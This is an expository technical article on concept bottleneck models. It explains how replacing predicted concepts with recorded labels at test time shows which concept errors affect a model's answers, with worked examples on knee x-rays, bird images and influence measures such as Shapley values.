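# Concept bottleneck models and test-time intervention: replacing predicted concepts with labels to find which errors matter

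## How a concept bottleneck model works

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that makes predictions in two steps. It first predicts a set of concepts, which are properties of the input that a person can name and check, and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) named the design and gave its best-known example, in which a radiologist works with a model that grades knee arthritis from x-rays. The radiologist might ask whether the model would still have predicted severe arthritis if it had not detected a bone spur. With a concept bottleneck model, the radiologist can test this by changing the number that represents the bone spur and rerunning the second step. An ordinary neural network doesn't allow this test because it predicts the grade directly from pixels and has no identifiable value for the bone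 spur.

A concept bottleneck model has the form $f(g(x))$, where $x$ is the input, such as the pixels of an image. The concept encoder $g$ turns $x$ into $k$ numbers, one per concept, written $\hat{c} = g(x)$. The label predictor $f$ turns those numbers into an answer, $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$. The recorded true labels are $c$ for the concepts and $y$ for the task. Concept error is the mismatch between $\hat{c}$ and $c$, and task error is the mismatch between $\hat{y}$ and $y$. Since $f$ receives only $\hat{c}$, the image can affect the answer only through those $k$ numbers, which is why they are called a bottleneck.

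Koh and colleagues shrink each knee x-ray to 512 by 512 pixels and feed it to $g$, a standard image-recognition network (ResNet-18) with ten outputs, one per clinical finding. The findings include bone spurs on the inner side of the thigh bone and narrowing of the joint space on the outer side. A small three-layer network, $f$, takes the ten numbers and returns a severity grade from 0 to 3. In a made-up example, a knee has no spur on the inner thigh bone and a true grade of 1, but an artifact in the image raises the spur output and $f$ returns 2.6. The wrong spur output is a concept error, and the grade's error of 1.6 is a task error. To answer the radiologist's question, we set the spur output to its value for "no spur", leave the other nine unchanged and run $f$ again. If the grade drops to 1.2, the severe prediction depended on the spur output. If it stays near 2.6, the other nine outputs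 were enough to produce it.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole et al., 2026) also illustrates this with a sparrow. The encoder fails to detect the bird's striped chest, and the label predictor predicts the wrong species. When a user switches "striped chest" on, the prediction changes to the right species.

The two-step design was in use before it was called a concept bottleneck model. Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, trained 65 separate classifiers for describable traits of a face, such as grey hair or eyeglasses. They collected the outputs for each photograph into a "trait vector", and a final classifier used the vectors of two photographs to decide whether both showed the same person. In the same year Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object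 classes by between-class attribute transfer*, used a layer of 85 attributes to recognise animals for which they had no training images, relying instead on a description of each animal in terms of those attributes. Networks trained end to end, from raw input to answer, soon overtook such systems in accuracy. Koh and colleagues revived the design with modern networks, mainly to study what happens when someone edits the concepts. The design has since spread beyond images. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, point out that a language model that answers a fixed list of questions, combined with a rule that maps the answers to a decision, is also a concept bottleneck model.

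### The two standard datasets

Training such a model takes examples with three parts: an input, an answer and a label for every concept. Skirzyński and colleagues note that labeling $m$ concepts multiplies the annotation cost by $m$, and few suitable datasets exist. Koh and colleagues used two that are still in use.

The knee x-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), a long-running American study of knee arthritis. It enrolled 4,796 people aged 45 to 79, according to *Osteoarthritis Initiative*, an overview by NIAMS, the US institute for arthritis research. Koh and colleagues kept 36,369 data points from 4,172 of these patients, each representing one knee at one visit. The model's final task is to predict the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a radiologist's rating of overall severity that normally runs from 0 to 4. Most of the finer findings were rated only for participants who reached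 grade 2 in at least one knee, so the concept labels cannot separate most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees. Koh and colleagues therefore merged those two grades, which left a scale from 0 to 3.

They started with 18 findings as candidate concepts and dropped the eight, including cysts, that were absent in at least 95% of the training data. Ten graded concepts remained: four for bone spurs (on the inner and outer sides of the thigh bone and shin bone), four for hardening of the bone at the same sites, and two for narrowing of the joint space.

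The birds come from CUB. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, assembled it from 11,788 Flickr photographs of 200 species. Crowdworkers marked each photograph for 312 yes-or-no attributes of colour, pattern and shape. Koh and colleagues used a majority vote within each species to give all its birds the same labels, then kept only the 112 attributes present in at least ten species.

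Wah and colleagues wrote 28 questions with several options each and made every option a separate attribute, for a total of 312. Belly colour alone has 15. Researchers therefore treat related attributes as a concept group. Suppose a bird has black wings and the encoder outputs "red wing: yes, black wing: no". Correcting only the first value would tell the label predictor that the wings have no colour, while correcting only the second would tell it that they are both red and black. Replacing the whole group at once corrects both values, just as a person looking at the photograph would by answering "black". Koh and colleagues grouped attributes by the start of their names, so every attribute that begins with `has_back_pattern`, whether solid, striped or multi-coloured, belongs to one group. On the knee x-rays they changed each of the ten concepts separately, although the four bone-spur ratings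 could arguably be grouped as well.

Skirzyński and colleagues surveyed 123 papers published since 2020 and found that 72 use CUB and six use OAI. Most general statements about concept bottleneck models therefore rely heavily on results from bird images.

### Three ways of training

The encoder and the label predictor $f$ can be trained separately, one after the other, or together, and Koh and colleagues compared all three. The choice matters for all the later experiments because it determines what kind of numbers $f$ is trained to take as input.

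$L_Y$ is the loss on the answer, which grows as $\hat{y}$ moves away from $y$, and $L_{C_j}$ is the loss on concept $j$. The index $i$ runs over the training examples.

Independent training solves two unconnected problems:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)});\, y^{(i)}\big), \qquad \hat{g} = \arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)});\, c_j^{(i)}\big)$$

Training fits the label predictor $f$ to predict answers from true concept labels, and the encoder to predict concept labels from images. Once the two parts are joined, $f$ receives the encoder's predictions, including its mistakes, even though it was trained only on true labels.

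Sequential training removes that mismatch. It learns $\hat{g}$ exactly as above, freezes it, and then fits the label predictor to the encoder's outputs:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat{g}(x^{(i)}));\, y^{(i)}\big)$$

Here $f$ receives predicted values in both training and use, so it can adapt to the encoder's usual errors. If the encoder often confuses two findings, $f$ can learn to give both less weight. The answer does not affect the encoder's training.

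Joint training lifts that last restriction and minimises a single weighted sum over both parts:

$$\hat{f}, \hat{g} = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)}));\, y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)});\, c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big]$$

Again $f$ receives predicted values, but these values now change during training, partly to match the concept labels and partly to make the answer easier to predict. The weight $\lambda$ controls how much matching the labels counts. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the concept labels lose their influence and the model becomes an ordinary black box with a narrow middle layer. Joint training approaches sequential training as $\lambda$ grows without limit. Koh and colleagues chose $\lambda = 1$ for the knees and $\lambda = 0.01$ for the birds. These values are not comparable, because the bird model sums 112 concept terms, while the knee model sums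 ten of a different kind.

In the 2020 experiments, all three training schemes did slightly better on the knee x-rays than the same network trained without concepts. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.418 grades for joint and sequential training, 0.435 for independent training, and 0.441 for the network without concepts. On the birds, all three schemes did worse than that network. The joint model misclassified 19.9% of the birds and the other two about 24%, compared with 17.5% for the network without concepts.

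*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) says that independent training keeps concepts closest to their human meaning but tends to perform worst because of the mismatch. The evidence that it performs worst is weak. It did somewhat worse on the knee data, but the gap was smaller than the variation in the independent model's error between training runs. On the bird data, independent and sequential training performed about equally well in 2020. They also do in the baselines listed in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), where independent training classified the species correctly 70.38% of the time and sequential training 69.87%.

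### What a concept looks like inside the model

So far, this section has described each concept as a number. In practice, a model can represent a concept in several ways, which differ in how much information they give the label predictor. Suppose the encoder gives an 80% probability that a bird has a striped chest.

The most restrictive option is to pass on a hard value. The model gives $f$ a 1 if a concept's predicted probability is above 0.5 and a 0 otherwise, so $f$ receives the same value for a confident yes and a marginal one. For mutually exclusive concepts, *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) makes the probabilities sum to one and passes on a 1 for the most likely concept and a 0 for the rest. Hard values suit work in which each concept has to keep its intended meaning, which is why *CB-SLICE* (2026), a method that explains a model's failures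 through its concept predictions, uses them. They complicate joint training because a threshold has zero slope almost everywhere, so the designer has to substitute an approximation that the learning algorithm can follow.

With soft values, the label predictor $f$ receives the probability, such as 0.8. With logits, it receives the raw score that the encoder computes before converting it to a probability. For a probability of 0.8, the logit is $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, about 1.39. Logits have no upper or lower limit, and learning tends to go more smoothly with them. Koh and colleagues used logits in their sequential and joint bird models. When they switched the joint model to probabilities, its error on species rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, and they suspected that squeezing the scores into the range from 0 to 1 makes optimisation harder. The choice did not arise for the independent bird model, whose label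 predictor learned from concept labels that are already 0 or 1, or for the knee models, which predict each graded finding directly as a quantity.

The richest option replaces the single number with a vector. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, have the network compute two vectors for each concept from the image: $\hat{c}_i^{+}$, for the case that the concept is present, and $\hat{c}_i^{-}$, for the case that it is absent. A small scoring function, shared by all concepts, reads the pair and outputs the probability $\hat{p}_i$ that the concept is present. The label predictor then receives a mixture of the two, $\hat{c}_i$, in which the "present" vector has weight $\hat{p}_i$ and the "absent" vector has the remaining weight, $1 - \hat{p}_i$. For the striped chest, the mixture is 0.8 of the first vector plus 0.2 of the second. With $k$ concepts and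 vectors of length $m$, the bottleneck is $k \cdot m$ numbers wide.

That extra room improves accuracy. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of model on the same image network. The embedding model's species accuracy was 76.9%, against 72.6% for a joint model with one number per concept. But the two vectors depend on the image, so two birds with the same striped-chest label can produce quite different vectors, and the difference may carry information unrelated to stripes. Researchers call this leakage, and it can also occur with soft values and logits.

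*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) fits nearly all of these variants into one scheme. The encoder outputs $k$ vectors of length $m$, and a scoring function turns them into $k$ probabilities for people to read. The ordinary model with one probability per concept is the case $m = 1$, where the scoring function returns its input unchanged. With embeddings, the user inspects each concept's probability, while $f$ receives its vector.

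### Reading a concept and changing it

Researchers can also look for concepts in a network with less effort and without a special architecture. They record the activity of a trained model's internal units on many inputs, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a concept from that activity. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains information about the concept.

Koh and colleagues trained linear probes to predict concepts from their standard models and found them less accurate than the bottleneck models' own concept predictions. On the knee data, the best probe had an average concept error of 0.68, against 0.53 for the bottleneck models. On the bird data, it got 9% of the attributes wrong, against 3%. This is perhaps to be expected, since only the bottleneck models had the concept labels during training.

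Even a perfect probe would not be enough to answer the radiologist's question. It would show that a certain combination of units increases when the x-ray contains a bone spur, but not whether the later layers use that combination, or how to alter the units so that only the bone spur changes. A network with separate outputs for the concepts and the grade has the same problem. However accurate its concept output is, overwriting it doesn't change the grade, because no path runs from one output to the other. Koh and colleagues also trained two-output networks, which had a lower task error on the birds (16.2%) than any of the bottleneck models. They left these networks out of the intervention experiments because changing the predicted concepts could not affect the task prediction.

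## What is replaced when a label overrides a predicted concept

Oracle substitution is the radiologist's edit with recorded labels in place of a person's judgement. Koh and colleagues simulated an expert in this way, using an "oracle" that returns the true value of any concept for a test image. The experimenter chooses a set of concepts $S$. The label predictor $f$ then receives the true value of every concept in $S$ and the predicted value of every other concept, and it computes a new answer:

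$$\hat{y}_S = f\big(\tilde{c},\, r(x)\big), \qquad \tilde{c}_j = \begin{cases} \phi_j(c_j, x) & \text{if } j \in S \\ \hat{c}_j & \text{if } j \notin S \end{cases}$$

The term $r(x)$ represents any information from the input that reaches $f$ through a residual path, which bypasses the named concepts. A standard concept bottleneck model has no such path, so it has no $r(x)$ term. The replacement operator $\phi_j$ converts a recorded label, such as "present", into an input that $f$ accepts.

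For one test example, the procedure is:

1. Run the encoder to get $\hat{c} = g(x)$, compute $r(x)$ if the model has a residual path, and store the ordinary answer $\hat{y}$.
2. Copy $\hat{c}$ to $\tilde{c}$.
3. For each concept $j$ in $S$, look up its label $c_j$, convert it with $\phi_j$ and write the result into position $j$ of $\tilde{c}$.
4. Run $f$ on $\tilde{c}$ and the stored $r(x)$, with no change to any weight, and store the new answer $\hat{y}_S$.

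If $S$ is empty, this returns the ordinary answer. Partial substitution puts some concept groups in $S$, and full substitution puts all of them in $S$.

Holding $r(x)$ fixed can weaken an intervention because, as Koh and colleagues point out, the residual path may also carry information about the concept. If $r(x)$ also encodes the bone spur, setting the spur output to "no spur" gives $f$ contradictory evidence, and the answer may hardly change. The concepts outside $S$ also keep their predicted values, although some newer models, including those in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), use the correlations between concepts when they apply an edit.

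Researchers usually call this procedure an intervention, a term that has a different technical meaning in causal inference. *Learning to Receive Help* (Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2023) warns against confusing the two meanings. Editing the model's output for bone spurs changes a number inside the model but does not change the knee itself.

Most of the difficulty is in choosing $\phi_j$, because the right substitute depends on how the model represents a concept. In the earlier bird example, the encoder gives an 80% probability of a striped chest, and we now assume the chest really is striped.

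| Representation | What $f$ receives before the edit | What $f$ receives after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Hard value | 1 | 1 |
| Probability | 0.8 | 1 |
| Logit | 1.39 | A high logit taken from the training data |
| Concept embedding | $0.8\,\hat{c}^{+} + 0.2\,\hat{c}^{-}$ | $\hat{c}^{+}$ |

### Overwriting a value

Replacement is easy for graded findings, hard values and probabilities because the label and the prediction are on the same scale. In the knee models, the experimenter replaces the predicted rating with the radiologist's. The only complication is that Koh and colleagues rescaled every finding by subtracting its training average and dividing by its standard deviation, so the value for "no spur" is negative rather than 0.

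With hard values, the edit changes $f$'s input only where the encoder was wrong. With probabilities, it also changes the input where the encoder's prediction was correct but uncertain, as the table shows for the striped chest. Replacing probabilities can therefore lower task error both by correcting mistakes and by removing uncertainty. To measure only the effect of correcting mistakes, an experimenter can leave out of $S$ every concept whose prediction is on the correct side of 0.5.

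Rounding also affects how much replacing concepts can improve accuracy. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) compared soft values with hard ones and with values drawn at random according to the predicted probability. The hard and random versions could start with a higher task error than the soft version, but replacing the most useful concepts first closed the gap quickly. Some of the improvement in a hard model may therefore only recover accuracy lost to rounding.

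Even simple overwriting requires a decision about concepts that aren't visible in the photograph. If a bird's wing is outside the picture, the bird dataset still has a wing colour for the species. According to the main text of the 2020 paper, Koh and colleagues replaced only visible concepts, but according to the appendix, they set concepts that weren't visible to "absent". The first procedure keeps the model's predicted wing colour, while the second gives $f$ an input in which the wing has no colour.

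### Logits have no true value

A label of "present" or "absent" corresponds to a probability of 1 or 0, which no finite logit can produce. Koh and colleagues therefore replaced the predicted logit with the 95th percentile of that concept's logits on the training data if the concept was present, and with the 5th percentile if it was absent.

This rule can give odd results for rare concepts. In the bird data, about one label in ten is positive on average. Suppose an attribute occurs in exactly 10% of the training images, and the encoder scores every bird with the attribute above every bird without it. The birds with the attribute then fill the top 10% of scores, and the 95th percentile falls in the middle of them. For half of these birds, writing "present" would lower a score that was already correct. If the attribute instead occurs in only ten of the 200 species, the fewest that Koh and colleagues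 allowed, the 95th percentile is about the lowest score of any bird that has it, so writing "present" gives the model only a very weak signal that the attribute is there.

Koh and colleagues suspected that the percentile rule partly explained why substitution helped their sequential and joint bird models less than their independent one. To test this, they also replaced concepts in the joint model that passes on probabilities instead of logits. This model was less accurate than the logit model to begin with, but replacing concepts improved it, unlike the logit model. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the two models have different weights as well as different operators. It still shows that two models with the same data, concepts and labels can give opposite impressions of whether concept errors matter.

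Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to leakage in training, which means the label alone can't determine what the logit should be. They fix the substitute in advance by adding a training term that pulls each concept's score towards a target, which is 3 if a yes-or-no concept is present and −3 if it is absent. After training, the experimenter replaces the predicted score with the same target. The label predictor has already learned from scores near that value, to the extent that the encoder learned to match the target.

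### Swapping an embedding

In a concept embedding model, the experimenter edits the mixing weight between the two vectors. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues give the example of a concept with a predicted probability of 0.1 that an expert knows to be present. Setting the probability to 1 changes the input to $f$ from $0.1\,\hat{c}^{+} + 0.9\,\hat{c}^{-}$ to $\hat{c}^{+}$ alone. In the 2023 paper, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues write this edit and the simple overwriting of a probability as one formula:

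$$\tilde{c}_i = q_i\,\hat{c}_i^{+} + (1 - q_i)\,\hat{c}_i^{-}, \qquad q_i = \mu_i c_i + (1-\mu_i)\,\hat{p}_i$$

The switch $\mu_i$ is 1 for concepts in $S$ and 0 for the rest. If the two vectors are the numbers 1 and 0, then $\tilde{c}_i = q_i$, which gives the ordinary model with probabilities.

After every predicted concept is replaced with its label, the ordinary model gives the same answer for any two birds with the same labels. A concept embedding model uses the same formula but may still give different answers, because the label only determines which vector is used, and the vectors themselves depend on the image.

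Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also prepare the model for these swaps. During training, a procedure called RandInt gives each concept a fixed chance of having its predicted probability replaced with the true label. When the replacement is "present", the error in the answer adjusts only the "present" vector. The label predictor thus learns from pure vectors as well as mixtures, and each vector becomes useful for predicting the answer. The swap may still work less well on unfamiliar inputs. *V-CEM* (2025) describes a variant whose concept vectors form tighter clusters. In tests outside the training distribution, this variant responded more strongly to corrections than the original design.

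### When the operator decides the result

A probabilistic concept bottleneck model, or ProbCBM, represents each concept as a probability distribution over vectors, with a centre that depends on the image. To substitute a label, the experimenter replaces the image-based vector with a learned one for "present" or "absent". Skirzyński and colleagues found a case in which this substitution has almost no effect. They generated pictures of robots whose type depends on their body parts by a known rule, so they knew which concepts mattered. In one version, three concepts determined the type, and 87.5% of the robots belonged to the common type. The ProbCBM's concept detector did no better than chance on two of the three concepts.

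| Model | Accuracy before substitution | After replacing up to three concepts | After replacing all concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck model | 83.9% | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| Concept embedding model | 86.4% | 93.3% | 95.9% |
| ProbCBM | 87.5% | 87.2% | 91.6% |

The ProbCBM gave every robot the common type, and correct labels for up to three concepts didn't improve its accuracy. Results from the other two models show that the concept errors did matter, but the ProbCBM's results alone would suggest they were harmless. Skirzyński and colleagues attribute the failure to how the ProbCBM learns its replacement vectors, which are fitted to the concept detector's output during training. If the detector can't tell whether a concept is present, the "present" and "absent" vectors end up nearly identical, and $f$ receives almost the same input whatever the label. The experimenters also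 edited only robots whose predicted type seemed likely to change, so an operator with little effect would also have led to fewer edits.

Before interpreting a small influence, the experimenter can check for this problem by writing "present" and then "absent" into the same position and comparing the two answers. If the answers are almost equal for a concept that ought to matter, either the operator is too weak or $f$ ignores the concept. Comparing the two substituted vectors distinguishes these explanations.

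Another architecture in the same benchmark, the energy-based ECBM, is an exception to the rule about the residual path. It predicts the answer from the image until someone edits a concept, and from the concept values afterwards. In a version of the robot task with a more even split of types, its accuracy fell from 87.3% to 85.0% when the experimenters supplied at most one correct label per robot, and rose to 91.0% when they supplied all of them. Each edit both corrected a concept and switched off the direct route from the image, so the drop doesn't mean that the correct label was harmful.

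### Controls that separate the label from the edit

Skirzyński and colleagues separated these effects by rounding each model's predicted probabilities to "present" or "absent" and substituting those values as if they were labels. This control keeps the model's own answer for each concept, so any change in accuracy comes from the edit itself. They then repeated the edit on the same robots and concepts with the true labels. The figures below are for the evenly split task, in percentage points of accuracy on the edited robots. The last column is the true-label result minus the rounded-prediction result.

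| Model | Own answers | True labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck model | 0.0 | +25.4 | 25.4 |
| Concept embedding model | −16.4 | +18.0 | 34.4 |
| ProbCBM | −15.3 | +3.2 | 18.5 |
| ECBM | −11.2 | −1.6 | 9.6 |

The ordinary model lost nothing because its label predictor already worked with hard values. For the ProbCBM, true labels did 18.5 points better than the model's own answers, but the edit itself did so much damage that a before-and-after comparison would show a gain of only 3.2 points.

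In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of using labels to edit concept scores, keeping the model and labels fixed. Their model scores an image on a long list of concepts, scores each class name on the same list, and chooses the class whose scores best match the image's. A language model wrote the concepts, and an object detector supplied the labels. Binary replacement overwrites all the image's concept scores with ones and zeros. Suppression keeps the scores of concepts labelled present and sets the rest to zero. Positive addition adds the same multiple of $\delta$, the 90th percentile of the positive scores, to the score of each concept labelled present and leaves the rest unchanged.

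They tested these edits on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and on the CUB bird dataset. For each edit, they measured the share of wrong answers that became right and the share of right answers that became wrong.

| Edit | ImageNet accuracy | Errors corrected | Errors created | CUB accuracy | Errors corrected | Errors created |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | – | – | 76.5% | – | – |
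| Binary replacement | 49.4% | 45.7% | 49.8% | 58.6% | 54.4% | 40.1% |
| Suppression | 50.7% | 27.0% | 44.0% | 52.5% | 12.0% | 35.0% |
| Addition of $0.5\,\delta$ | 87.1% | 41.1% | 2.7% | 83.2% | 60.7% | 9.9% |
| Addition of $1\,\delta$ | 84.7% | 51.1% | 7.8% | 77.2% | 61.1% | 17.8% |
| Addition of $2\,\delta$ | 77.3% | 52.8% | 17.3% | 71.7% | 59.4% | 24.5% |

Depending on how they are applied, the same labels can lower ImageNet accuracy by 32 points or raise it by five. Counting only corrected errors would rank the methods wrongly. Binary replacement corrected a larger share of ImageNet errors than the gentlest addition did, but it fixed only about 4,200 answers while turning about 20,300 right answers wrong, for a net loss of 16,162 images.

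Shi and colleagues give three reasons why binary replacement fails. It discards the strength of each score, it gives the classifier inputs unlike those in training, and it treats every concept that the detector missed as absent. Their other results suggest that the missed concepts caused much of the drop in accuracy. Suppression preserves the strength of the labelled concepts, yet it did about as badly as binary replacement on ImageNet and worse on the birds. The detector had searched each image only for concepts written for its correct class. When Shi and colleagues removed only the concepts outside that search, ImageNet accuracy rose to 86.5%. Suppression also removes concepts that the detector looked for and didn't find, and accuracy falls to 50.7%. Because the search depended on the correct class, the labels also reveal something about the answer, which makes positive addition look better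 than it is.

Shi and colleagues also tested whether positive addition works through the named concepts, since boosting any few scores might help, for instance by making the model more decisive. They randomly shuffled the concept positions, so that a label for one concept boosted the score of another. The shuffle preserved the number of positive labels per image and the overall spread of concept frequencies. With an addition of $0.5\,\delta$, accuracy averaged over five shuffles was 81.1% on ImageNet and 53.5% on CUB, compared with 87.1% and 83.2% when the labels went to the right concepts.

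The gain therefore depends on matching each label to its own position. The gap between the matched and shuffled edits is 6.0 points on ImageNet and 29.6 on CUB, but it doesn't measure only the benefit of correct labels. On CUB, most of the gap comes from the harm done by misplaced labels, and the matched edit improved on the unedited model by only 6.7 points. The shuffle also doesn't remove the problem of labels that reveal the class, because it scrambles that information too.

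### Editing a network that had no bottleneck

An ordinary network has no position in which to write a label. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, found a way to edit one by searching for new activity in a middle layer. They split a trained network at that layer into an earlier part $h$, which turns the input into a list of activations $z = h(x)$, and a later part that turns $z$ into the answer. The edit takes three steps:

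1. Train a probe $q$ to predict the concepts from $z$, using a small set of examples with concept labels.
2. Starting from $z$, search for activations $z'$ from which the probe predicts the desired concept values $c'$, while staying as close to $z$ as possible.
3. Run the later part of the network on $z'$.

The second step minimises a sum of two terms:

$$z' = \arg\min_{\tilde{z}}\; \lambda\, L_C\big(q(\tilde{z}),\, c'\big) + d(z, \tilde{z})$$

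The first term measures how far the probe's output is from the desired concepts, and $d$ is the straight-line distance between the old and new activations. The weight $\lambda$ (unrelated to the one in joint training) sets how strongly to enforce the concepts. To replace only the concepts in $S$, $c'$ can combine their true labels with the probe's predictions for the others.

This method alters the units for one concept by making the smallest change that satisfies the probe. It doesn't guarantee that only that concept changes, because the probe covers only the concepts it was trained to predict, and the search can alter anything else in the layer. The size of the effect also depends on choices unrelated to the concept errors. On a set of animal photographs, Laguna and colleagues got larger improvements with a larger $\lambda$ and with a nonlinear probe.

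The method worked on unmodified networks for the animal photographs and for artificial data. It failed on two collections of chest x-rays, where supplying the correct findings didn't improve the networks' predictions. Laguna and colleagues suggest that those networks may rely less on the listed findings. An inaccurate probe could also explain the failure. The probe's average score for ranking images by concept (AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.74 on one of the x-ray collections, compared with 0.99 on the animals. Laguna and colleagues warn that edits through an inaccurate probe are likely to be spurious. We therefore can't tell from a failed edit whether the network ignores a finding or represents it in a way that the probe missed.

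They then retrained the later part of the network to give correct answers from edited activations, leaving the earlier part and the probe unchanged. On the artificial data, this made edits more effective even with about 50 labelled examples. On the chest x-rays, the retrained networks responded better to correct findings than a concept bottleneck model did. This is useful for a doctor who wants a model that accepts corrections. But because the retrained layers have learned to use the edits, a fall in error after substitution measures how the new network responds to them, and is only weak evidence that the same concept errors caused the original network's mistakes.

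## How the influence of a concept group is measured

The influence of a concept group is the fall in average task error when the group's recorded labels replace the model's predicted values. The experimenter has to choose whether the other groups keep their predicted values or already have their recorded labels, because this choice can make the same group's influence small or large.

### Three measures

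Let $R(S)$ be the average task error over $n$ test cases after the true labels replace every group in the set $S$:

$$R(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y^{(i)},\, \hat{y}_S^{(i)}\big)$$

For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the loss $L$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so $R(S)$ is the share of wrong answers. For a knee grade, $L$ can be the squared error. $R(\text{none})$ is the model's ordinary error. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same quantity and holds any residual path fixed.

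The influence of a group $G$ alone is

$$R(\text{none}) - R(G)$$

This measures how much the error falls if someone corrects only $G$. It is useful to a radiologist who has time to check one finding, or to a developer choosing a single repair.

The influence of $G$ last is

$$R(\text{all but } G) - R(\text{all})$$

This is how much error the mistakes in $G$ cause when every other group is correct. It helps a developer who already plans to fix the other groups decide whether $G$ is worth fixing too.

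The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages over everything in between. The experimenter lines up the $m$ groups in some order, substitutes them one at a time, and records how much the error falls when $G$'s turn comes. The Shapley value is the average of that fall over all possible orders:

$$\phi_G = \sum_{S \,\subseteq\, \text{groups other than } G} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[R(S) - R(S \cup \{G\})\big]$$

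The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the groups in $S$ come before $G$. In every order, the falls in $R$ add up to the total improvement, $R(\text{none}) - R(\text{all})$, so the Shapley values divide that total among the groups.

$R(\text{all})$ is the error that remains after all concept errors have been corrected. Better concept prediction usually can't reduce the error below this level, although substituting only some of the concepts can occasionally do better than substituting all of them if a remaining concept error offsets a mistake by the label predictor.

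### An example with two groups

Suppose a model diagnoses 100 patients from two concept groups, A and B, each either present or absent. The model outputs "severe" only if it predicts that both are present. The last four columns of the table give the number of wrong diagnoses after each substitution.

| Patients | Truly present | Predicted present | Truly severe | None | A | B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
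| 10 | A and B | Neither | Yes | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 | A and B | B only | Yes | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | A and B | A only | Yes | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Neither | Neither | Yes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | B only | Neither | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | Same as predicted | Same as true | Model is right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **100** | | | | **20** | **14** | **18** | **2** |

From the totals in the bottom row, we can compute all three measures.

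| Group | Times wrong | Alone | Last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 20 − 14 = 6 | 18 − 2 = 16 | 11 |
| B | 32 | 20 − 18 = 2 | 14 − 2 = 12 | 7 |
| Sum | | 8 | 28 | 18 |

Correcting both groups removes 18 errors. The groups' influences when corrected alone add up to only 8, because they leave out the ten patients for whom the model missed both groups and who are helped only by correcting both. Their influences when corrected last add up to 28, because they count those ten patients twice, once for each group. The Shapley values split the ten equally, so A gets 11 (the 6 patients who need only A corrected, plus 5) and B gets 7 (the 2 who need only B corrected, plus 5).

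The two errors in $R(\text{all})$ occur on patients who have severe disease but neither finding. The model predicted both concept groups correctly for these patients, so the errors have another cause, perhaps a concept missing from the model.

With only two groups, all three measures give the same ranking, because the gap between A and B is always $R(B) - R(A)$, here 4. With three groups, the rankings can differ. Suppose a model makes ten errors that are fixed only when both A and B are corrected, and four that need only C corrected. Corrected alone, A and B each have an influence of 0 and C has 4. Corrected last, A and B each have 10 and C still has 4. Someone who tests one group at a time would fix C and wrongly conclude that A and B are harmless.

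The opposite problem occurs when correcting either A or B is enough to repair the same ten answers. Each group then has an influence of 10 when corrected alone and 0 when corrected last, so someone who looked only at the second number would dismiss both groups. The Shapley value is 5 for each group in both situations, so it doesn't distinguish between them. The influence alone and the influence last are therefore worth reporting with it.

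*Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) describes a replacement that seemed to have no effect. An automated portfolio manager operates in a simulated market that switches between hidden regimes, such as a bull market and a crisis. A detector estimates the current regime, a generator uses the estimate to draw possible returns, and an allocator picks the portfolio. The detector was poor, yet replacing its estimate with the true regime changed the risk-adjusted return (the Sharpe ratio) by only 0.041, with a margin of error of 0.153. But even with the true regime, the generator reproduced only 29% of the real difference in average returns between bull markets and crises, so its errors could have kept a better detector from improving the result. Alzahrani therefore records the detector's importance as unresolved. Similarly, in a concept bottleneck model, correcting one concept group can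 appear to have little effect because another group still contains errors.

Computing exact Shapley values requires $R(S)$ for all $2^m$ sets of groups. Verghese and colleagues ran all 32 sets and all 120 orders for a model with five concepts. With 50 concepts there are more than $10^{15}$ sets, so they sampled 512 random orders. Their aim was to find harmful corrections, but sampling random orders can also estimate Shapley values. Each run takes little compute because the experimenter can store the encoder's outputs and rerun only the label predictor.

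### Errors that cancel

In a variation of this example, five of the 60 patients whom the model got right throughout instead have only B, but the model predicts that they have only A. Their disease isn't severe, and the model predicts this correctly because its two concept errors cancel out, so it still predicts only one of the two groups.

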